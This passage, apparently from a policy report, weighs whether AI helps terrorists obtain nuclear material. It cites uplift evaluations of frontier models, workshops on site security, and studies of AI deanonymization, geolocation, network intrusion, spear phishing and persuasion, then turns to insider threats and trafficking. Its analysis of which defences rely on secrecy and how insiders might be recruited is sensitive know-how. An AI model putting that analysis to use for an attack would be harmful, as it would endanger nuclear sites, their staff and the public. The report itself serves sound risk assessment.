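A chain of hurdles gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. If there are n attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 0.0015 from the worked example, ten attempts give about 1.5 percent. The ceiling of 0.02 also applies only to a single attempt, so ten attempts with later stages certain to succeed would give 18 percent.

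A group can also repeat a single stage. If its chance of producing a sound design is 0.5 and it can start afresh after a failure, a second try raises the overall chance to 0.75. AI could make second tries easier where the work consists of reading, calculating and checking. It would help less after a failed theft, because the thieves may be dead or in prison and the guards on alert.

The number of attempts depends on how likely success looks. Bunn thought that most groups would act when they saw a good opportunity, so better security would discourage some attempts as well as defeat others. In his example, security improvements halve the chance that a theft succeeds, cut the chance of a black-market purchase by 40 percent and make each group a fifth less likely to try. The ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 percent, but would fall only to about 17 percent without the drop in attempts.

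Mueller's argument relies on the same effect. Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?*, a 2008 column about his work, concluded that Osama bin Laden probably wouldn't bother because the odds were so poor. Mueller's chapter on nuclear alarmism for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, mentions a memo, found on an al-Qaeda laptop in 2004, that advised members to use what was available and not be discouraged by what they couldn't get.

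AI could weaken this deterrent without giving any real help. A group that wrongly believed a model had solved its technical problems might begin a project it would otherwise have dismissed. If that tripled the number of attempts and the chance of success per attempt stayed the same, the small overall risk would roughly triple. The extra attempts might well be less likely to succeed than average, since overconfident beginners would make them, and some would lead to arrests before anyone got near the material. AI could also reduce the number of attempts by describing the difficulties accurately, or by making other kinds of attack easier and so more attractive. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

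### Measuring uplift at each stage

Since the record of attacks can't show whether AI has moved a bottleneck, researchers look at the separate stages, some without using probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from a hazard, such as a model with dangerous knowledge, to the harm. It treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as a "linear" risk, meaning that misuse leads fairly directly to harm without feedback loops. Its worked example is a biological weapon, and it has no separate pathway for a nuclear one. Such a map can show where someone might intervene, but not which stage limits a group most or how much AI has changed that stage. The "linear" label also fits badly because terrorists and governments respond to each other.

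Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the change directly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only a search engine and other public tools. Another had an unreleased frontier model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help, so that the researchers could distinguish the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one.

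Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. They judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, which is the estimate a multiplicative model needs. The framework counted uplift as substantial only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant and at least 10 percent of that measure's range. The improvement had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

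The nuclear exercise covered only the first part of the pathway. Its 135 participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 trying to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. They did not plan how to design or build a device. The experts found no substantial uplift, although they rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 26 percent of the nuclear plans made with its help. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without making people's plans much better than a search engine would. Only the radiological plans showed substantial uplift, and Amazon changed the model before release until it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

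The framework also tests whether plans made with AI are likely enough to work. Technical experts gave the nuclear plans an average 8 percent chance of delivering the material, and specialists in terrorism and crime gave them 14 percent. Both are below the study's threshold of 17 percent, the share of 23 known thefts and illicit transfers in which nobody recovered the material. This test does not measure how much AI improved the plans. The threshold is uncertain because it leaves out any undetected thefts.

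The 10 percent rule for uplift is weakest at the bottleneck, because it requires a rise of ten percentage points however low the starting chance is. In the worked example, raising the chance of getting material from 2 to 11 percent would make an attack more than five times as likely but would not meet the threshold. A rise in the chance of a sound design from 50 to 60 percent would meet it, while making an attack only a fifth more likely. Gupta and colleagues had a practical reason to set a minimum, since raters can hardly tell a 2 percent chance from a 4 percent one. But a finding of "no substantial uplift" at a very hard stage could still miss a change that makes an attack several times as likely.

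The choice of participants also limits the nuclear result. None had completed more than two courses in nuclear science, and each worked on a plan for hours rather than months. Gupta and colleagues left out experts because they wanted to know whether AI enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. This question is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release a model, but a group capable of building a nuclear device would probably include trained people. Trained people might need less help than beginners, or they might get more out of the model because they could recognise its mistakes.

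## Can AI help a group to find and steal nuclear material?

Help with stealing the material would raise a group's maximum overall chance of success. A thief has to choose a site, plan a way in and out, and carry the material past guards, barriers and alarms. AI is much better suited to the first two tasks than to the third.

### What the 2025 workshops concluded

In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts, who had had little contact with each other. Lackner and Kara, who wrote up the results, describe two online meetings, in July and October, and consultations with people from both fields. Lackner is a former senior nuclear security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Kara is an AI safety researcher. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build AI models, paid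 for the series, though Lackner and Kara present the findings as their own.

The organisers asked which AI capabilities would most help someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility. They also asked how assessing this risk differs from assessing risks to other infrastructure and to computer networks, and which countermeasures would work best. They considered only the worst outcomes: theft of the material most directly usable in an improvised device, and sabotage that would harm people beyond a site's perimeter. They left out attacks on AI systems that nuclear facilities use. Focusing on site security let the participants avoid the classified details of weapon design.

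Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases. In target selection, the attackers decide which facility to attack. In planning and skill building, they work out a detailed plan and acquire the skills it requires, by learning them, paying for them or automating them. In execution, they carry out the plan.

Participants generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two phases. The civil nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations, but there is so much published material, much of it highly technical, that most attackers could not draw useful conclusions from it unaided. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this openness may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them by hand. A model that can quickly read all of the material and explain the technical parts removes some of the protection that its volume and difficulty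 provided. Participants expected such a model to help attackers pick a weaker target and plan faster, but did not expect entirely new kinds of attack.

The more sites differ in security, the more a group gains from choosing its target well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group could attack any one of ten sites, with a 0.1 percent chance of getting away with the material at nine of them and a 1 percent chance at the tenth. If the group chose at random, its average chance would be 0.19 percent. If an AI system always identified the weak site, the chance would be 1 percent, more than five times as high, even though the group would be no better at overcoming a site's security. A system that found the weak site only half the time would still almost triple the 0.19 percent chance. If all ten sites were equally secure, the choice of site would make no difference.

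Real sites differ in how well they are protected, as NTI's figures on national security requirements suggest. The differences are probably smaller among the sites that matter most here, because governments follow a graded approach, with the strictest protection for weapons-usable material. Many groups also have little choice of site. A group may have supporters in only one country, and a thief who already works at a site doesn't need to choose one.

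### What the workshops could not show

The workshops gathered expert opinion and ran no experiments. Neither published account gives the number of participants or how many held each view, and the Frontier Model Forum calls its findings preliminary. Nuclear security experts may have good reasons for concern that they cannot publish, since much of what they know about weaknesses at sites is sensitive or classified. The same secrecy makes it hard for AI companies to build realistic tests, because they cannot easily check whether a model's answers about a real site are right.

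Public information about a nuclear site may be wrong or years out of date, and operators change their equipment and procedures without announcing it. An AI model that combines old documents might produce a convincing but outdated description of the site. A group planning a theft would have to send someone to check, and would risk attracting attention by doing so.

Past attacks provide little evidence for testing the experts' opinion. The Energy for Growth Hub, an energy policy group, counts only 91 attacks on nuclear facilities and other targets connected with the industry between 1970 and 2020. These include assassinations of engineers and bombings by opponents of new power plants, and few resemble an attempt to steal weapons material. The trial by Gupta and colleagues does not test the opinion either, because its participants planned to buy and smuggle material, not to steal it. The best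 available measurements come from other kinds of investigation.

### AI as an investigator

The closest match to what the workshops feared is a test of whether AI agents can identify people by combining scattered text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what each person had written and asked it to search the web for the person's identity. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67 percent), gave a wrong name 25 times, and almost always declined to answer in the remaining cases. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

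This result partly answers the workshop participants who doubted that sifting data was anything new. Older software could match records only if someone had already put them into a structured form. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues adapted an older matching method to link Hacker News accounts to professional profiles, and compared it with a system built on language models. When 99 percent of the proposed matches had to be correct, the older method found 0.1 percent of the true matches and the newer system found 45 percent. Language models have made it much easier to search ordinary prose from many places automatically.

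The models' main advantage over a skilled human investigator, though, was speed. Lermen and colleagues say their system used the same clues a good investigator would notice and did in minutes what might take a person hours. That speed matters a great deal to someone who wants to identify thousands of people, but less to a group that needs to understand a handful of sites and has months to do it. Such a group would gain more from a model that could explain technical documents its members could not follow, which this test did not measure.

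The test was also easier than real investigations in some ways. People who link an account to their professional profile are not trying hard to stay anonymous, and every person in the test had an identity for the agent to find. The agent was also tried on 33 scientists who had given partly redacted interviews about their work, and it identified nine, as far as the researchers could tell. A nuclear operator employs professionals to decide what to withhold, so public documents may neither state nor imply the fact a thief needs, and in that case an agent could not recover it by reading them.

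Models can now also infer where a photograph was taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three champion players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of a street photograph. The best model named the right country 91 percent of the time, and the champions did so 90 to 97 percent of the time. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, scored 58 to 69 percent. Their lower scores are somewhat reassuring, because a group hiding from AI companies' monitoring would want a model it could run itself. But *GeoRC* tested no large open-weight models, so the small models' scores probably understate what such a group could use.

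Naming the country in a photograph does not show that a model can understand a building, and a thief would rarely need help with it, since the locations of most nuclear facilities are no secret. The models also often reached a conclusion first and then supported it with details that were not in the photograph. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he suspected the models recognised a place for many reasons at once and then looked for evidence. Thieves would rely on such details when planning a theft, so a correct guess about the location would not make up for invented ones.

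Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of picture. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models and found 61 percent accuracy on images resembling social media posts, but poor results on ordinary street scenes. Newer models are not always more accurate. In a test by the investigative group Bellingcat, reported by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, two versions of GPT-5 placed a Dutch beach in France and did worse than some older models.

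Mistakes can also build on each other. An experiment described by CJR, a journalism magazine, tested whether models could identify where and when news photographs were taken and who took them. Once a model had the place wrong, it often got the date and the photographer wrong too. A plan for a theft has many more steps, and each depends on earlier ones.

Professional investigators describe the benefit as modest. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared AI to an electric whisk replacing a hand whisk, "just the same job done quicker", with a person still needing to check the result. Models have improved since Willison (2025) quoted him in April of that year. An investigator can check a photograph against others of the same place, but a thief has no comparable way to check a guess about a guarded store.

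A 2026 review, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, found a similar pattern in written material. Even a small open model was good at sorting relevant documents from irrelevant ones, but the models did badly at picking out the specific names and technical details an investigator needs. Those models are several generations old, and current ones are surely better at this. Still, finding the right documents is easier than drawing the right conclusion from them, and the evidence that AI helps is strongest for finding documents.

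These tests make the workshops' main finding plausible. AI probably makes it easier for people with little training to collect and understand public information, including information about nuclear sites. The tests give much less support to the idea that a model could reliably work out what a site has kept secret.

### Which defences depend on secrecy

A group that had chosen its target well would still have to get past the security there. The Frontier Model Forum describes the main principle of protection as defence in depth, which means surrounding each target with several independent layers of physical and computer security so that no single failure lets an attacker through. If a group had a 1 in 5 chance of getting past each of three independent layers (the numbers are again invented), its chance of getting past all three would be 1 in 125. If whatever defeated one layer also defeated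 another, the chance would rise to 1 in 25, the same as with only two independent layers. Lackner and Kara warn that AI might help attackers spot weaknesses that several systems share.

During an attack, cameras and other sensors detect the intruders, barriers delay them, and armed guards respond to stop them. A barrier only helps once someone knows that it is under attack. If the barriers would hold the thieves for ten minutes and the guards need eight to arrive, the guards have two minutes to spare if the alarm sounds at the start, but arrive a minute too late if it sounds three minutes later. Designers therefore try to detect intruders as early as possible.

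The parts of this system depend on secrecy to different degrees. A thick wall delays intruders almost as long even if they have read all about it. Detection depends more on secrecy, because it works best when intruders don't know how they are being monitored. The response falls in between, because a strong guard force can win even if the attackers know its size, but a weak one may need to keep its size secret. Transport relies most on secrecy, because a vehicle on the road has fewer layers of protection than a store, so operators restrict information about schedules.

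Some secrets are also easier to replace than others. An operator that suspects a leak can change a schedule or a patrol within days, but the layout of a building may stay the same for decades. If AI does make it easier to infer what operators have not published, it will do the most lasting damage at sites that depend on keeping such fixed features secret. Sites that rely mainly on strong barriers and capable guards would lose little.

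For the same reason, knowledge gained in the first two phases might not be enough for a group to complete the third. Lackner and Kara conclude that an attack on the highest-risk facilities would probably still require physical access. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nuclear security has physical barriers and mature protection that biological and computer security lack. A good plan can help thieves avoid some mistakes, but armed guards can still stop them, and the group has to find people who are willing and able to face those guards.

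### Cyberattacks in support of a theft

Workshop participants also thought that AI could help an attacker break into a nuclear site's networks by writing computer code. A cyberattack could support thieves on the ground by interfering with the systems that detect intruders or by collecting information that the site keeps private, though the thieves would still have to remove the uranium or plutonium physically. Both kinds of support would weaken the layers of security that depend most on secrecy and early warning.

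Of the AI abilities relevant to theft, breaking into computer networks has the strongest evidence. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. The designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse for the test, and the public would not normally have access to the models in that state.

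Criminals are already using less capable systems. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In the NCSC's view, attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

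*UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware is highly likely to hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a vast scale. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the British government's public register of national risks now includes AI-enhanced cyberattacks on civil nuclear power plants.

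Most of this concerns disruption and extortion. Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files and demand money, and they can attack hundreds of organisations until one pays. Nuclear thieves would have to get into one particular network, stay undetected and disrupt it just as a team arrives on site, so greater scale helps them much less than it helps the gangs. A power plant is also usually the wrong place to look for weapons-usable material.

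AI could matter more in a combined physical and computer attack, by replacing the skilled hacker a group would once have had to recruit. A group that would never have considered a cyberattack could then attempt one, although the attempt might alert the site before anyone reached the fence if security staff noticed the intrusion. A site can also send guards whenever a camera or alarm suddenly stops working.

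### What isolated control systems prevent

Nuclear facilities often keep their most important control systems separate from the internet and from ordinary office computers. If the separation is complete, which engineers call an air gap, remote attackers have no network connection to those systems, even if they use a highly skilled AI agent.

Incomplete separation gives much less protection than a true air gap, because a firewall between two connected networks makes the path between them harder to use but does not remove it. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models attacked industrial control systems they had not seen before. The models achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case, they reached the control system in just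 over 16 minutes after starting from a break-in at the edge of the network. They had a path to follow, however well guarded it was.

Even a true air gap does not stop a person with authorised access from carrying software in or information out, deliberately or by accident. It also protects only the systems behind it. Staff records, delivery arrangements and building documents may be on ordinary office computers, and thieves could find that information more useful than control of a machine. A contractor who connects a laptop for convenience, or a manager who wants to see live data from home, can also break the air gap by creating a link that the site's security plan does not show.

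At a site with strong isolation, even an AI system that is very good at breaking into networks would therefore need somebody on the inside to carry its attack across the air gap, knowingly or not.

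## Can AI help to recruit or deceive an insider?

An employee with the right access can get past the fences and guards that stop an outside thief, and may be able to carry nuclear material out of storage. If AI made such people easier to find, deceive or recruit, it would make the material easier to get.

### Insiders in past thefts and sabotage

Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material that investigators have explained. In the remaining cases, the material disappeared without anyone noticing, so they suspect insiders there too. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee of a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1998, several insiders at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms, potentially enough for a bomb.

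Insiders have also committed much of the known sabotage. In the early 1980s, one set off explosives on top of a reactor's steel pressure vessel. In 2012, somebody apparently sabotaged a diesel generator at an American nuclear plant. Bunn and Sagan think both saboteurs were trying to send management a message, not spread radioactivity. The Belgian saboteur of 2014 remains unidentified, and the motive is unknown.

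These cases show how much damage an insider can do, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders can recruit one, because Bunn and Sagan do not describe any of these people as working for a terrorist group. Al-Qaeda reportedly tried to recruit insiders and failed. According to the National Academies, Belgian police discovered that people connected to the Islamic State had secretly watched a senior nuclear official who worked at sites with enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. It is unclear what they wanted from the official.

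The closest case to a terrorist insider in this record is Sharif Mobley, an American labourer who worked at five nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He could move around without an escort except in the most sensitive areas. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. No recruiter is known to have used him against a plant while he worked there, and power plants seldom hold weapons-usable material.

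### How sites guard against their own staff

Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before they get access and watching for signs of trouble afterwards. It would not have excluded Smirnov, who had a good record. Mobley told coworkers to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report this, but apparently none of them did.

Under a two-person rule, nobody can enter a sensitive area or handle material alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 100 chance of recruiting any given employee. Its chance of recruiting both members of a randomly chosen pair would be 1 in 10,000. If AI tripled the chance for each person, the chance for the pair would rise ninefold, to about 1 in 1,100. The rule would be weaker, but still a strong defence.

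That calculation treats the two employees as independent, but they may not be. Colleagues can share a grievance, or one can recruit the other. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which about a tenth were conspiracies of several insiders. However, when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts in most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

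Coercion can defeat both vetting and the two-person rule. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million from a vault that took two managers to open. Both men may have been loyal until that day. Such a crime requires weapons and nerve, which AI does not provide.

Material accounting means recording how much material a site holds and measuring it regularly to check whether any is missing. It doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty the way vetting does, but it reveals a theft only afterwards. The many seizures of material that no owner had reported missing also suggest that it often fails. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise managers never to rely on a single security measure.

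### Finding a susceptible employee

A group that wants an insider has to work out whom to approach. AI can probably help it find out who works at a site and what they have written online, as the experiments on identifying people from scattered text suggest. Judging which of them might help with a theft is much harder.

In a November 2025 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw and colleagues warn of "mass microtargeting". Microtargeting is the advertising practice of using data about consumers to tailor a message to each one. In the mass version, an AI system sorts a large number of people into groups of targets, and an attacker then reaches them through private emails, calls or social media messages. They worry that an adversary could use it to harass, deceive or extort people with nuclear responsibilities. They consider traditional insider defences poorly suited to this because those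 defences treat a person's vulnerability as something an adversary cannot change.

The warning comes from interviews with specialists and mainly concerns the staff of nuclear forces, such as missile crews, rather than guards and technicians at civilian sites. The attacker they have in mind is usually a state that wants to distract or demoralise many people at once, perhaps during a crisis. Such a state could succeed by making thousands of people slightly worse at their jobs, but that would not help a thief, who needs one or two people to do something drastic.

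Shaw and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell to show how much personal data can reveal. Given enough data on people's social media activity, a computer model judged their personalities better than their spouses did. But researchers can measure anyone's personality with a questionnaire, so data on it are plentiful. So few people have ever stolen nuclear material that a model has almost no data from which to learn who would be willing to do it.

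Because willing insiders are rare, most of the people an AI system flags would also be false positives. Suppose one of a site's 1,000 employees would agree to help, and the system has a 90 percent chance of flagging that person but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would produce about 50 wrong names and probably the right one, with no way to tell them apart. That list would be much shorter than 1,000 names, but the group would still have to approach dozens of people who would refuse.

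### Tricking an employee into a small lapse

An employee who would never knowingly help a thief might still open a harmful link or tell a supposed colleague something confidential. Bunn and Sagan quote an American security expert who thinks careless or complacent staff are a greater threat than malicious ones, partly because they often help outsiders without meaning to. Lackner and Kara list tailored phishing among the ways AI might help someone plan an attack on a nuclear site. Tailored phishing, or spear phishing, uses messages made to look legitimate to a particular person to get them to click a link or give something away.

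People fell for phishing long before AI could write it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns run between 2016 and 2020, in which 19,341 employees clicked on 12.5 percent of the messages they received. To find out what AI adds, researchers have to compare AI-written messages with human-written ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports such a comparison with 101 participants. In the control group, which received ordinary phishing messages, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent both for messages tailored by human experts and for messages that an AI system researched and wrote without help. The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the identical results don't establish that AI and the experts were equally good.

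In a much larger field experiment, Stefan Czybik and colleagues sent simulated phishing messages to 7,741 university employees as part of the university's security training. About 10 percent of those who received a personalised AI message clicked, compared with about 4 percent for generic messages. But of the 99 people who received a personalised message written by a researcher, 24 percent clicked. The AI messages cost about three cents each, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved. BIFOLD adds that the real effect of AI may be larger, because the team used simple models that ran on its own computers and had told the employees to expect a test.

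The low cost matters little to a group interested in one nuclear site, because the researcher needed only about seven minutes to write each message by hand. At that rate, the group could write to all the relevant staff in a few days. AI would help most if nobody in the group wrote the staff's language well.

An attacker who needs only one click can succeed even with a low click rate. If 20 employees each receive a message and decide independently, a generic message that fools 4 percent of people has a 56 percent chance of fooling at least one employee. At 10 percent the chance is 88 percent, and at 24 percent it is over 99 percent. A site's managers should therefore assume that someone will eventually click, with or without AI, and make sure one click does little harm.

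Personal details can also give an attacker away. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated phishing messages that an AI model had written for them using four levels of information about their jobs. Each extra level raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28 percent. Accurate details made messages more believable, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The participants knew the messages were fake and only said what they would do. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who knows little about a site's routines could do worse by pretending to know them.

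None of these experiments took place at a nuclear site. They measured whether people clicked a link, not whether an attacker could then get anything useful. A successful message might give an attacker access to information on a site's office computers, but a click would not by itself release uranium from storage.

### Persuading someone to commit a grave crime

Recruiting a willing thief means persuading an employee to risk prison and perhaps contribute to mass murder. No ethical experiment could test that, so the evidence comes from studies of much smaller requests.

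The most impressive results are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. The human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the models shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the fundraisers.

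In their last experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and conversations with an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The models' advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited one set of AI conversations to the length and speed of human messages, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Facts can change someone's view of a policy, but an employee who refuses to help terrorists does not refuse for lack of information. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A theft may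 take months to prepare, and the recruit would have to stay willing throughout.

The participants were also strangers paid to chat, with at most a pound at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ for more serious decisions.

Getting someone to act is also different from changing their mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who didn't.

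If that pattern extended to crime, AI would be more useful for pushing a sympathiser like Mobley into action than for converting a loyal employee. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no penalty, and many people who share a violent group's views never do anything violent. The result also makes finding the right person more important for a group, and that is the task for which AI has the least data to learn from.

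A patient recruiter might try to influence someone gradually instead. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Support moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance on that measure. In a separate group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

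One reason was that 40 percent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers chose a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage it. Those who did hear the arguments changed their views only slightly more. The covert group was also more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

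This experiment is a poor guide to recruitment by a chatbot that poses as a friend or lover, because such a chatbot could bring up its subject as often as its operators chose. It is better evidence against the fear that someone could covertly insert radical ideas into an assistant that nuclear workers already use. A terrorist group would also need control of that assistant, which it is unlikely to get.

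Average effects might still understate the danger, since a group needs only one recruit. Suppose that willingness to help with a theft follows a bell curve, and that only people four standard deviations above the average would agree, or about 3 in 100,000. If a conversation moved everyone by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation about basic income did, the number would more than quadruple, to about 14 in 100,000. This calculation almost certainly overstates what AI could do, because people are far firmer in refusing to commit a terrible crime than in their views on welfare payments. Even on these figures, a group would have to talk to about 7,000 employees to expect one recruit.

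### Exposure and informers

AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, but a group looking for an insider can't safely use that ability. If each employee approached had a one in ten chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 65 percent after ten approaches and over 99 percent after 50. A single report could put the whole site on alert and start a police investigation. Unlike a ransomware gang, a group that has chosen its site may not be able to move on to another target.

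Online approaches also leave a written record that an employee can hand to the police. A recruiter who talks in person can watch for hesitation and stop before saying anything incriminating. Text gives an AI system fewer signs of hesitation, though the system may be more patient than a person and does not reveal the recruiter's accent or face.

An employee who agrees to help may be the greatest danger to the group, because that person could be working with the police and the group would have difficulty finding out online. Investigators can also use AI to pose as sympathetic insiders in far more conversations than their officers could manage. The group would eventually have to meet its recruit or trust them with part of the plan, and AI can't establish that the recruit is trustworthy.

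These risks apply mostly to attempts to recruit a willing thief. A phishing message reveals much less about the sender's aim than a recruitment offer does, and a site that receives hundreds of them may not connect one with a theft. AI therefore looks more useful for tricking employees than for recruiting them.

### Using AI to spot insider threats

Lackner and Kara recommend that nuclear sites use AI to detect phishing and train their staff to recognise approaches by chatbots. There is some evidence that AI can detect phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, a model from 2024 correctly classified 97.25 percent of 381 emails and never mistook a legitimate message for phishing. Ordinary filters may do far worse. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial filter caught only one of 3,949 messages.

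Disloyal employees are harder to find than suspicious emails, and their rarity is as much of a problem for the site as for a recruiter. A system that flagged 50 innocent people for every real threat would create a lot of work for the security staff, but they could investigate those people discreetly. A recruiter who approached the same 50 would almost certainly be caught. AI therefore helps the site more than the recruiter here, provided that the site's managers don't treat a flag as proof.

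AI might also help them connect separate warnings. Before the American army officer Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was following his emails to a suspected terrorist. Neither office saw the detailed army records that might have alarmed them. A system with access to both the emails and the records could have connected them.

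But organisations often have the evidence and do nothing. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, in which 97 percent had already worried supervisors or colleagues by their behaviour and their employers had ignored it. About 92 percent of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Software that monitors everyone's messages could add to employees' resentment. Bunn and Sagan also recommend cheaper measures, such as dealing with bullying managers and handling complaints properly, which leave fewer angry employees for a recruiter to find.

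## Can AI help a group to buy material or controlled equipment unnoticed?

A group that can't break into a nuclear site or recruit someone inside it might try to buy what it needs. Weapons-usable material is sold only illegally, and anyone offering it may be a swindler or a police officer. Established companies openly sell dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, but governments control its export and a company can refuse a sale. AI could help with the office work of buying equipment, but it would help much less with buying material.

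### The market in stolen nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. States reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency thinks that 359 of them, about 8 percent, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. It sees no such connection in 68 percent and cannot tell in the other 24 percent. Only 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material. Most of the rest involved items such as industrial and medical radiation sources or contaminated scrap metal.

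Even genuine nuclear material is often useless for a bomb. In October 2026 Georgia's security service arrested a man who planned to sell uranium-238, which is not fissile, for $700,000, according to Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026).

Known cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium are rare. An IAEA factsheet (2019) lists 12 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018, about one every two years. NTI's *Illicit Trafficking* counts nearly 20 known cases of unauthorised possession, involving almost 20 kilograms in total, and reports that seizures have declined since the 1990s. Most seizures were of gram quantities, and the last of a kilogram or more was in 1994.

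The IAEA includes fraud in its trafficking figures because a scam may show that someone intends to acquire or supply nuclear or other radioactive material. Some sellers offer material that isn't radioactive, and some apparent traders work for the police. In 1994, for example, German officers posing as buyers intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

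A more recent sting caught Takeshi Ebisawa, an experienced Japanese drug and weapons trafficker. He negotiated for about three years with an undercover agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and offered uranium and then plutonium to a supposed Iranian general who was also part of the sting. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison (DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026)). An American laboratory found weapons-grade plutonium in samples that one of his partners had shown the agent, so at least some of what he offered was real. NTI's *Plutonium, Drugs, and the Japanese Mafia* asks who supplied it and whether there is more.

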